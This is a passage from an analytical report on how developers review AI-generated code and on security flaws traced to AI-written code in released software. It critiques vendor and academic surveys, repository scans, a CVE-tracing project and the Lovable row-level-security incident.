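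Sonar also found that 38% of developers think AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, while 27% think it takes less. Sonar reports this as a separate finding about effort, but ITPro's headline presents the 38% as developers explaining why they don't check AI code. The developers who find review hardest may be the ones who do it most carefully.

Sonar has a clear commercial interest. Its report has a chapter on SonarQube as the "essential verification layer for AI code", and Okuneva, in *Managing the tricky relationship between AI and code security*, uses the survey's security findings to recommend the product. But Sonar published the full range of answers, so readers can see how it arrived at its headlines.

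ITPro's *AI-generated code is in vogue* reports on a 2025 survey by Cloudsmith, which sells a service for managing software packages. In the survey, 67% of developers said they review code before it goes into use. The other 33% may review some of their code, leave it to a colleague, or never look at it. ITPro does not give the sample size or the exact question. About 20% said they trust AI code "completely", five times the share Sonar reported, and that gap is another reason not to treat any of these percentages as precise.

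### Who knowingly ships vulnerable code

Checkmarx, which sells tools that look for vulnerabilities, had the polling company Censuswide survey 2,350 people in 14 countries in March 2026 (Checkmarx, *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues*, 2026). The respondents were developers, application-security managers and chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for a company's security.

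Anderson (2026) reported in *Devs know AI code is riddled with holes, but ship it anyway* that 70% of developers believe AI-generated code has more vulnerabilities and that 30% knowingly ship vulnerable code, but both figures need correcting.

The 70% figure is a share of the developers among the 2,350 respondents, and accounts differ on what it measures. Checkmarx's *The Future of Application Security in the Era of AI* reports that these developers said AI code introduced more vulnerabilities than manual code. In the report's launch post, they confirm that AI tools introduced more vulnerabilities in 2025, which could mean more than in the previous year. *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI* says 70% of respondents discovered more vulnerabilities, with 31% calling the increase significant. Only the first version compares AI code with human code, and it relies on developers'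 impressions.

Sonar's respondents had a different impression. When asked how AI had affected their team's technical debt (the extra work that poor code creates later), 17% chose "increased security vulnerabilities" and 18% chose "reduced security vulnerabilities". The two surveys don't directly contradict each other, because some people may have noticed more vulnerabilities without thinking of them as technical debt. But developers have not settled on the view expressed by Checkmarx's 70%.

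The 30% is the share who gave a particular reason for deploying vulnerable code. According to Palmer (2026), in *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs*, 75% said that their organization had knowingly deployed vulnerable code, and respondents gave these reasons:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| They believed other safeguards reduced the risk enough | 30% |
| They hoped nobody would discover the vulnerability | 30% |
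| They had to meet a deadline | 27% |
| The vulnerability was too difficult or slow to fix | 27% |
| Nobody detected it until after deployment | 27% |

The question covered all vulnerable code, including code that people wrote, so the survey doesn't show how many developers knowingly ship flawed AI code. The last reason also makes little sense as an explanation for knowingly deploying a vulnerability.

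The other reasons involve a problem that more review would not solve. In the earlier formula, d is the share of flaws that later checks catch, assuming somebody then fixes them. That assumption is wrong when a team finds a vulnerability but releases the program without fixing it.

Checkmarx also compared organizations by how much of their production code AI had written. In organizations where the share was 1–20%, 14% of respondents said they often deployed vulnerable code, compared with 47% where it was 81–100%. Checkmarx concludes that AI code multiplies risk. That may be true, but the figures rely on respondents' own estimates, and a company in a hurry might both use more AI and release more known flaws.

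### Merging code without understanding it

TestMu AI, which sells an AI-based testing platform, published *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026). The 81% includes any team that has ever merged such code, so a team that did it once counts the same as one that does it every day. The figure also lacks a comparison with human-written code, which developers don't always fully understand either.

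In a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, LeadDev asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe a more useful question: how confident were they that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones? *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that only 26% were very confident. The remaining 74% would include anyone who was fairly confident, so this figure has the same weakness as Sonar's 96%.

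### The Leiden survey

Academic surveys are much smaller, but the researchers who run them aren't selling a product. *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports 105 valid responses from a survey of developers that Leiden University researchers ran between May and July 2024. They recruited respondents through personal contacts, conferences and LinkedIn, and about half were not professional developers.

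Participants rated their proficiency in writing secure code as beginner, intermediate or advanced, once for working without AI and once for working with it. Overall, 20% rated themselves higher with AI, 24% lower, and 56% the same. The pattern varied with experience:

| Experience | "Advanced" without AI | "Advanced" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Student or learning | 0% | 23% |
| 0 to 2 years | 0% | 8% |
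| 3 to 5 years | 28% | 28% |
| 6 to 8 years | 56% | 44% |
| 9 to 11 years | 71% | 29% |
| More than 10 years | 70% | 10% |

(The last two categories overlap in the paper's table. The questionnaire's top category was "more than 11 years".)

Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that experienced developers know more about the flaws in AI code, while beginners may overestimate themselves because they know less. Beginners could also be right that an assistant helps them, since they have more to gain from it. People may also have understood the question differently. Half of the most experienced group rated themselves beginners with AI, which makes more sense as a description of their skill with a new tool than of the security of their finished code.

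The experience groups are also small. The percentages for the most experienced group fit a group of ten people, seven of whom called themselves advanced without AI and one with it. The paper reports a correlation of 0.94 between experience and self-rated proficiency without AI, and almost none with AI. Both correlations can be reproduced from the six groups' average ratings, so they seem to be based on six data points instead of 105 people. The survey shows that some experienced developers worry about their own work with AI, but it can't measure how common this is.

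In the same survey, 44% of participants said they spend more time on security reviews of AI code than of their own code, and 20% disagreed. 82% recommended thorough review before integration, more than any other practice. But only 12 people mentioned thorough review when asked in an open question what they currently do. People often skip open questions, so 12 is surely an undercount, but it is also much easier to recommend a practice from a list than to follow it.

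### Fifteen engineers, interviewed and observed

Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers and then watched 14 of them work with an agent. They divided the engineers into three cohorts by when they started their careers:

| Cohort | Started work | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI | Before 2022 | 6 |
| AI-era | 2022 or 2023 | 4 |
| AI-native | 2024 or later | 5 |

The engineers chose one of three tasks: adding a function for updating a user's profile, setting up a new project, or fixing a program that mixed up different people's uploaded files. The instructions didn't mention security, and, as noted earlier, neither did anyone's first prompt. (One passage in the paper says that 12 of the 14 left it out, which conflicts with the statement elsewhere that all of them did.)

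Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One, from the AI-era cohort, noticed that the profile function took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could have changed another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other, from the pre-AI cohort, finished the task and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent's answer included attacks that flood a program with requests, which the engineer hadn't considered. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

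Bappy and colleagues describe this as a move from preventive to reactive security. A developer writing the profile function by hand must decide where the user's identity comes from, and may think about security while deciding. With an agent, the developer describes what the function should do, and the agent decides where the identity comes from. Security then comes up only if the developer thinks of it while reading the agent's code, when they are also under pressure to finish.

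This is a plausible account of how assistants change the work, but the study can't establish that they changed it. The researchers didn't observe anyone working without AI, so they relied on what people remembered. Review experiments by Braz and colleagues showed that developers also overlook security in code that people wrote.

A developer's cohort didn't predict whether they caught problems, but the cohorts were not very different. Nobody had more than five years of experience, and two members of the pre-AI cohort reported only two years, which doesn't fit a start before 2022. The study therefore provides little evidence about developers with long careers.

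In the interviews, one engineer from the pre-AI cohort said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and admitted to not reading the code line by line. Another described the assistant as a junior colleague whose work needs checking. Engineers who used this comparison described reviewing code more carefully, but they didn't reliably ask for secure code in the observed sessions.

### Stated reasons for skipping review

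Developers and managers often mention deadlines. In the Checkmarx survey, 27% gave a deadline as a reason for deploying vulnerable code. An engineer in the study by Bappy and colleagues blamed executives who push AI without understanding its security problems. ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* reports that, in a survey by the testing company Tricentis, 32% of organizations knowingly ship untested code, and it connects this to putting speed ahead of quality. These are reasons for releasing flawed or untested code, which is related to skipping review but not the same. The experiment by Oh and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because security experts in it cited limited time after keeping planted flaws.

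The evidence that developers have too much code to review is stronger because company records support it. In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains report of similar pressure. These complaints match the decline in human review at the company that He and colleagues studied.

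Unfamiliar code also makes review harder. In the Leiden survey, 41% disagreed that the logic of AI code was easier to understand than the logic of their own code, and 29% agreed. A survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, found that understanding and debugging code had become the main bottleneck (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). These results don't show that people skip review because the code is unfamiliar, and some might read unfamiliar code more slowly and carefully.

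Some developers rely on other checks. One engineer interviewed by Bappy and colleagues called testing "the main thing for AI stuff", although he also wanted people to read the changes. In Sonar's survey, 57% of those asked said their team uses static analysis on AI-generated code. In LeadDev's survey, 47% said their organization relies on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. There is less evidence about whether developers trust colleagues to catch problems. Bappy and colleagues found that junior engineers more often treated security as something to catch in review, but did not find that they skipped reading the code themselves because somebody else would do it.

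Several engineers in the same study said they review code less when it is for internal use or an experiment, a reason the vendor surveys largely miss. This can be sensible, but experimental code sometimes ends up in a product.

### How people can distrust code and still accept it

In Sonar's survey, 96% of respondents don't fully trust AI code and 52% didn't completely agree that they always check it, so at least 48% belong to both groups. There are good reasons for this apparent contradiction.

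One reason developers may skip review is that reading code takes time now, whereas a flaw may cause no trouble until later. Suppose that 5% of changes contain a mistake, reading a change takes 20 minutes, and fixing a mistake later takes two hours. Even a developer who catches every mistake spends 20 minutes per change to save an average of six (5% of two hours). A developer can therefore expect one change in 20 to be wrong and still save time by not checking.

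The calculation changes if the mistake is a vulnerability that costs the company and its customers 100 hours. Reading would then save an average of five hours per change. But the developer who skips the reading may not be the one who pays, and may have moved to another project by the time somebody finds the flaw. (All these figures are invented.)

Developers who distrust AI code may also check it for the wrong thing. Sonar asked whether people trust AI code to be functionally correct. A developer who doubts this can run the program, see the right output, and stop worrying, even if the code contains a flaw like the joined query. In the same survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, but knowing this in general doesn't help a developer recognize a particular case.

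Developers may not act on their distrust of AI-written code. In the Leiden survey, 43% of respondents lacked confidence in the security of AI code compared with their own, and Kudriavtseva and colleagues cite a qualitative study by Klemmer and colleagues that found similar distrust. The practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but mostly didn't check them very differently.

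### How self-reports can mislead

Developers may overstate how much they check, because professionals are expected to review code. "Checking" can also mean anything from a glance to a line-by-line security review. Twelve of the 14 engineers who worked with an agent missed the unstated security problems, and some of them would probably have said truthfully that they had checked the code.

Survey answers may also understate how much developers check. A careful developer who skips the occasional throwaway script can't completely agree that they "always" check AI-written code. Sonar asked only about checks before committing, which leaves out later review of the pull request. Research sessions can also make people look less careful than they are. One engineer was satisfied with the agent's code in the study but said he wouldn't be satisfied with it at work.

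Answers about a whole organization are even less reliable, because people in different jobs know different things. In the Checkmarx survey, 11% of CISOs said their organization had gone a year without a breach, compared with 8% of developers and 1% of application-security managers. Only 12% of the security managers called their organization's use of AI coding "standardized and governed", compared with 27% to 28% of CISOs and developers.

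The session recordings and approval logs described earlier avoid some of these problems, but they don't show how carefully people looked for vulnerabilities. Researchers could design a better survey by asking developers about one recent change, including what they read and what they were looking for, and comparing their answers with the project's records.

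## Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code in released software

Researchers can study released code directly instead of relying on developers' accounts of how they check it. Public repositories contain the code that developers kept, and vulnerability databases list many of the flaws that people later found in it. But it is hard to tell which lines an AI tool wrote, because accepted suggestions look much the same as code a developer typed.

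### How researchers identify AI-written code

A developer may label AI-written code with a comment such as "written with ChatGPT". Such comments are easy to search for, but a mention of a tool often doesn't mean the developer used it. In *Developers and Generative AI*, Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026) inspected 933 GitHub commits, issues and pull requests whose wording suggested Copilot use. Only 281 (30%) described real use. The researchers also point out that this method covers only developers willing to disclose AI help.

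A second source is the commit record, where many coding agents leave a signature, such as a co-author credit. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI tools in security fixes, treats a signature as evidence that an agent took part in the commit. An instruction file for agents, such as CLAUDE.md, is weaker evidence because it shows only that the project is set up for them. Inline completions usually leave no signature, and developers can remove the ones that agents leave. Some developers blame an AI tool in the commit message. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searched for phrases like "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and collected 914 candidates, but this method finds only mistakes that somebody noticed and attributed to AI.

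If the developer left no comment or signature, researchers can use a classifier, a statistical model that estimates from the code itself whether an AI tool wrote it. When most code is human-written, even a low error rate can produce many false positives. For example, if AI wrote 100 of 1,000 functions, and a classifier correctly flagged 90 of them but also wrongly flagged 5% of the 900 human-written ones, it would label 135 functions as AI-written, including 45 written by people.

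*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) applied a classifier to commits from the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities. Some types of weakness were overrepresented in the code labeled as AI-written, and nearly identical insecure code appeared in unrelated projects. The study attributes this to shared models, but code that people had copied could also produce the pattern if the classifier tends to label formulaic code as AI-written. The study also reports that AI-introduced defects lasted longer when review was shallow.

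These methods can find flaws in AI-written code that developers kept, but none of them shows whether anyone read the code before accepting it.

### Two scans of labeled code

For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu, Liang and colleagues searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" and checked the results by hand. They kept 733 Python and JavaScript files, 672 linked to Copilot and the rest to CodeWhisperer or Codeium. More than half came from projects whose descriptions said AI had written everything. They scanned each file with two static analysis tools, then removed false alarms and any weakness that didn't seem to be in the AI-written part.

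The paper reports weaknesses in 200 files, or 27.3%, which it rounds to "around 30%". The 628 weaknesses belonged to 43 CWE types. The most common, with 114 cases, was the use of insufficiently random values. Some of these cases may not matter much, because games made up about 16% of the Python files, and a predictable number is harmless in most games, though dangerous in a password-reset link. SQL injection appeared 27 times.

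Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, used a similar search in February 2024 and collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They excluded 586 files in which the search phrase was not in a comment. In nearly half of those, the word "from" was part of an ordinary import statement. Of the remaining 7,117 files, 861 (12.1%) had at least one weakness with a CWE number.

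Surikov cites the 12.1% in a sentence about Python, which makes it look like the rate for that language. The original paper shows that it covers all three languages, and that Python's rate was higher:

| | Fu and colleagues | Schreiber and Tippe |
|---|---|---|
| Most common tool | Copilot | ChatGPT |
| Scanners for each file | Two | One |
| Python files with a weakness | 29.5% | 16.2% to 18.5%, depending on the tool |
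| JavaScript files | 24.2% | 8.7% to 9.0% |
| TypeScript files | Not studied | 2.5% to 7.1% |
| All files | 27.3% | 12.1% |

The mix of languages explains little of the gap. If Schreiber and Tippe's sample had contained only Python and JavaScript, in the same proportions as Fu and colleagues' sample, their overall rate would have been about 13%. The choice of AI tool doesn't explain much either, because Schreiber and Tippe found similar rates for ChatGPT and Copilot within each of those two languages.

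The second scanner probably matters more. Bandit, which Fu and colleagues added for Python, reported 235 security issues, and they counted 387 weaknesses in Python altogether. The files also differed. They excluded solutions to simple programming exercises, which give a developer few chances to make a security mistake, and included many files from projects written entirely by AI.

Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the median distance from the comment to the first security weakness was 43 lines, so people may have written some of the flawed code. Their ranking of tools is also doubtful. They report one weakness per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python code and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, which would make Copilot much safer. Dividing the paper's total lines by its total weaknesses gives one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which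 reverses the order. Schreiber and Tippe may have averaged the figures differently, but the paper doesn't support choosing one tool over the other.

As *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out, neither study compared the AI-written code with human code that does the same job. A rate of 12% or 27% could be higher or lower than the rate in code the same developers would have written by hand.

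### AI-written and human code in the same projects

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, come closest to a fair comparison of AI-written and human-written code. They searched for code comments naming any of 11 AI tools and matched each comment to the function or file it described. For each piece of AI-written code, they looked for one or two human-written pieces of similar size in the same project and language, preferably in a nearby folder. They took the human code from before the project's first known use of AI to reduce the risk of including unlabeled AI code.

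CodeQL, one of the scanners in the two earlier studies, gave these results:

| CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | AI-written code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk alerts | 0.514 | 0.52 |

AI-written code had the lower alert rate in the first row, but about half of those alerts concerned unused code, which is rarely dangerous. Without the two main categories of unused code, the rates would be roughly 5.6 and 6.6. The high-risk row matters more for security, and the two kinds of code were about equal there overall. AI-written code had more high-risk alerts in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

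Developers who label AI code may be the ones who check it most carefully, so unlabeled AI code could be worse. The AI-written and human-written functions also did different jobs, even when they were in the same folder.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, reached a less favorable result for coding agents. They used almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that records their work with an agent and publishes the logs. The tool attributes each committed line to the agent or the person, so the researchers didn't need to rely on comments. They ran a scanner called Semgrep before and after each commit and counted the new findings:

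| Who wrote the committed lines | New findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Only the person | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.15 |
| The agent, at least 99% | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues call the last group "vibe coding". Their definition is looser than Karpathy's because it can include developers who let the agent write everything but still read every line. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56% when they also wrote code themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the difference could reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

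The nearly fourfold gap between agent-written and human-only commits may overstate the real difference. The rate for all commits together was 0.13. If that figure pools the three groups, agent-written commits supplied at most about 6% of the lines, although they came from 41% of the sessions, and the human-only commits must have been far larger in total. Very large commits often contain copied libraries or automatically generated files, which would lower the rate per line for reasons unrelated to how carefully people write. The researchers also didn't match the groups by task, and agents may have done more of the work where security mistakes are easy to make.

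AI may have written some of the code labeled human-only. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 205 repositories in this dataset in August 2026 and found a median of only eight logged sessions per repository. If a developer used another assistant outside those sessions, the tool could have counted the resulting code as human.

The two comparisons may still be compatible. Mao and colleagues studied code that developers had fitted into established projects and found about as many high-risk alerts as in human-written code. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the rate was also close to the human one when a person wrote part of the commit, and much higher only when the agent wrote practically everything. Human involvement would explain this pattern if it removes flaws, but so could differences in projects and users.

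Results also depend on the agent and the measure. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests appeared to contain a password or other credential written into the code, compared with 2.2% of human ones and 0.5% of OpenAI Codex's. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 security-related pull requests written by agents, and the scan flagged at least one new issue in 104 of them (15.4%). A few pull requests accounted for much of the total, with one containing 109 issues, while the median among those affected was three.

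*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a much larger study of bugs in general, searched 180 million repositories for signs of agents. When a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to that file was by an agent less often than agents' share of commits would predict. Developers also reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. These results suggest that agents don't fill projects with obvious bugs, but, as explained earlier, bug fixes and reverts are poor indicators of vulnerabilities.

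### Tracing a published vulnerability to an AI tool

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* uses public security advisories to trace flaws back to the code that caused them. It therefore starts with flaws that have already been reported and fixed, instead of scanner findings.

If the order-history flaw had its own advisory, the software would trace it roughly as follows. It would find the commit that fixed the flaw by replacing the joined query with a parameterized one. It would then use git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the joined query came from. If that commit had an AI tool's signature, a language model would examine the fix to understand the flaw, then assess whether the signed commit introduced it, since git blame may point to a commit that only moved or reformatted the line.

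According to its methodology page, Vibe Security Radar looks for the signatures of 40 tools and uses a language model that may misclassify borderline cases. The Georgia Tech SSLab code repository gives a precision of about 80% for an initial screening step, so about one in five of the cases that step passes on would be wrong. A more thorough investigation follows, but the repository gives no error rate for the final list.

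By March 24, 2026, the project had linked 78 vulnerabilities since May 2025 to AI-written code, 43 of them rated high or critical. Several involve OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can control through chat services. In one case, OpenClaw verified senders by comparing their display names with a list of approved IDs, so anyone could pass the check by changing their display name to an approved ID. In another, OpenClaw did not check for symbolic links when it copied media files, so an attacker could overwrite files outside the permitted folder. Most of the AI group in the Stanford experiment made a similar mistake on the restricted-folder task.

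The project traced both flaws to commits involving Claude Code. It doesn't record whether a person read those commits, so neither case is evidence of unreviewed code.

### How many cases the tracing misses

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the project's monthly counts for 2026 as 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Those three months account for more than two-thirds of all the cases. The dashboard's coverage ends on March 24, so it doesn't show whether the rise continued.

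The researchers estimate that the true number is five to ten times higher. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, explained part of the reasoning in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. OpenClaw had more than 300 security advisories and seemed to be heavily vibe-coded, but most traces of AI were gone, so the team could confirm AI's role in only about 20. If AI wrote the flawed code in all 300 cases, the true number would be about 15 times the confirmed one. OpenClaw is an extreme example, though, and the multiplier for a typical project could be much lower.

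The published count also leaves out flaws for which the project found no fix, because it needs the fix to trace the flaw. It found fixes for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned. If AI caused the same share of flaws in the other 76%, the total would be about 325, roughly four times the published count, before allowing for missing signatures. A true total of five to ten times the published count is therefore plausible. But many advisories without a public fix concern commercial software whose code is private, and nobody outside those companies knows how much of it AI wrote.

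Zhao also warned against dividing the number of confirmed cases by the number of advisories. The resulting share, below 0.2%, would count every untraceable flaw as human-written. The counts also can't be used to rank AI tools, because a tool that signs its commits will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't.

### Why the monthly count rose

The number of traced vulnerabilities depends on four things:

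traced vulnerabilities = lines of AI-written code × flaws per line × share discovered × share traceable

The count rose almost sixfold between January and March. If the amount of AI-written code doubled, people found flaws twice as often, and signatures became 50% more common, the count would rise sixfold (2 × 2 × 1.5) with no change in the number of flaws per line. These figures are hypothetical, but there is evidence that both the amount of AI-written code and the use of signatures have grown.

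In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the share in which the agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Agents sign many of their commits, so AI-written code becomes easier to trace as developers move from inline completion to agents.

People are also finding more vulnerabilities of every kind, partly with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that published vulnerabilities were running 46% above that year's forecast, and attributes this to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports that GitHub had issued nearly six times as many CVE numbers by mid-May as a year earlier. The Georgia Tech project takes many of its cases from GitHub's advisories, so its count would probably have risen even if AI-written code had stayed the same. Empirical Security's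 *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that the monthly total had already been growing faster since October 2022, before AI coding tools were in wide use.

Some of the new CVE entries describe flaws that do not exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that 54 were AI fabrications. Fake entries affect raw CVE totals more than the Georgia Tech count, which includes only flaws that a commit fixed.

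OpenClaw accounted for about 20 of the 74 cases confirmed by March 20, and for five of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard. Popular new projects attract people looking for flaws, and a few months of attention to one program can change a total this small.

Comparisons by Mao and colleagues and by Baumann and colleagues give mixed evidence on flaws per line. The Georgia Tech count can't settle the question because it doesn't measure how much AI-written code exists.

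Apiiro, which sells software for managing security risks in code, reported in 2025 that AI-generated code at its large customers was producing more than 10,000 new security findings a month by June, ten times as many as six months earlier. This widely repeated claim has the same problem, since it counts findings per month rather than per line of code or per commit. If those companies also accepted ten times as much AI-written code in June, the rate per line didn't change. The findings are also alerts from Apiiro's own product.

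Apiiro also reported that developers with AI assistants made three to four times as many commits as those without. This figure can't be combined with the tenfold increase to calculate how much riskier each commit became, because the tenfold increase is between two months, while the difference in commits is between two groups of developers.

### Missing database rules in Lovable applications

The best-known case of insecure AI-built applications is CVE-2025-48757, which involves Lovable, a service that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. Many of its users are not programmers and may never look at the code.

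Applications built with Lovable commonly stored their data with Supabase, a hosted database service. A visitor's browser sends requests directly to the database, using a key that is meant to be public and that anyone can find in the page's code. Rules inside the database, called row-level security, protect the data by determining which rows each visitor may read or change.

For the order-history page, the rule could look like this:

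```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "customers read their own orders"
ON orders FOR SELECT
USING (auth.uid() = customer_id);
```

The first command turns on the protection. The second lets logged-in customers read only the orders that carry their own ID. Without these commands, the page can still show Dana only her own orders, because the code in her browser requests only those. But Eve can copy the public key, request the whole table, and receive everyone's orders without using SQL injection or a password.

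Matt Palmer, an employee of Replit, a Lovable competitor, discovered the problem in March 2025 on a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. He could retrieve data about the site's users by changing a request. He and a colleague, Kody Low, then scanned 1,645 Lovable applications and found 170 (about 10%) with missing or inadequate access rules. The exposed data included names, email addresses, financial information and secret keys for other online services. In some cases an outsider could also change the data.

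Palmer notified Lovable in March. In April, the company added a security scan, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule worked. A rule ending in `USING (true)` would pass such a check and still let everyone read every row. Palmer published the vulnerability in late May. Lovable disputes the CVE, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting their own application's data. It also acknowledged publicly that its security was not yet where it wanted it to be.

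Lovable's argument is weaker than GitHub's similar position that users must review what they accept. A Copilot user sees the proposed code and is usually a programmer. Someone who asked Lovable for a web page might not know that the database needed rules, and nothing on the finished page would show that they were missing. Palmer and Low's 10% figure covers only applications that their owners had made public, and nobody has published a comparable scan of similar applications built by hand, whose developers also forget these rules.

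The flaw was a missing database setting, so someone reading the application's code, or a scanner looking for dangerous lines in it, might have missed it. The most direct check is to create two accounts, log in as one, and request the other's orders straight from the database, then repeat the request without logging in. If either request returns an order, the access rules don't work. The test takes a few minutes and doesn't require reading any code, but somebody has to know it is needed.
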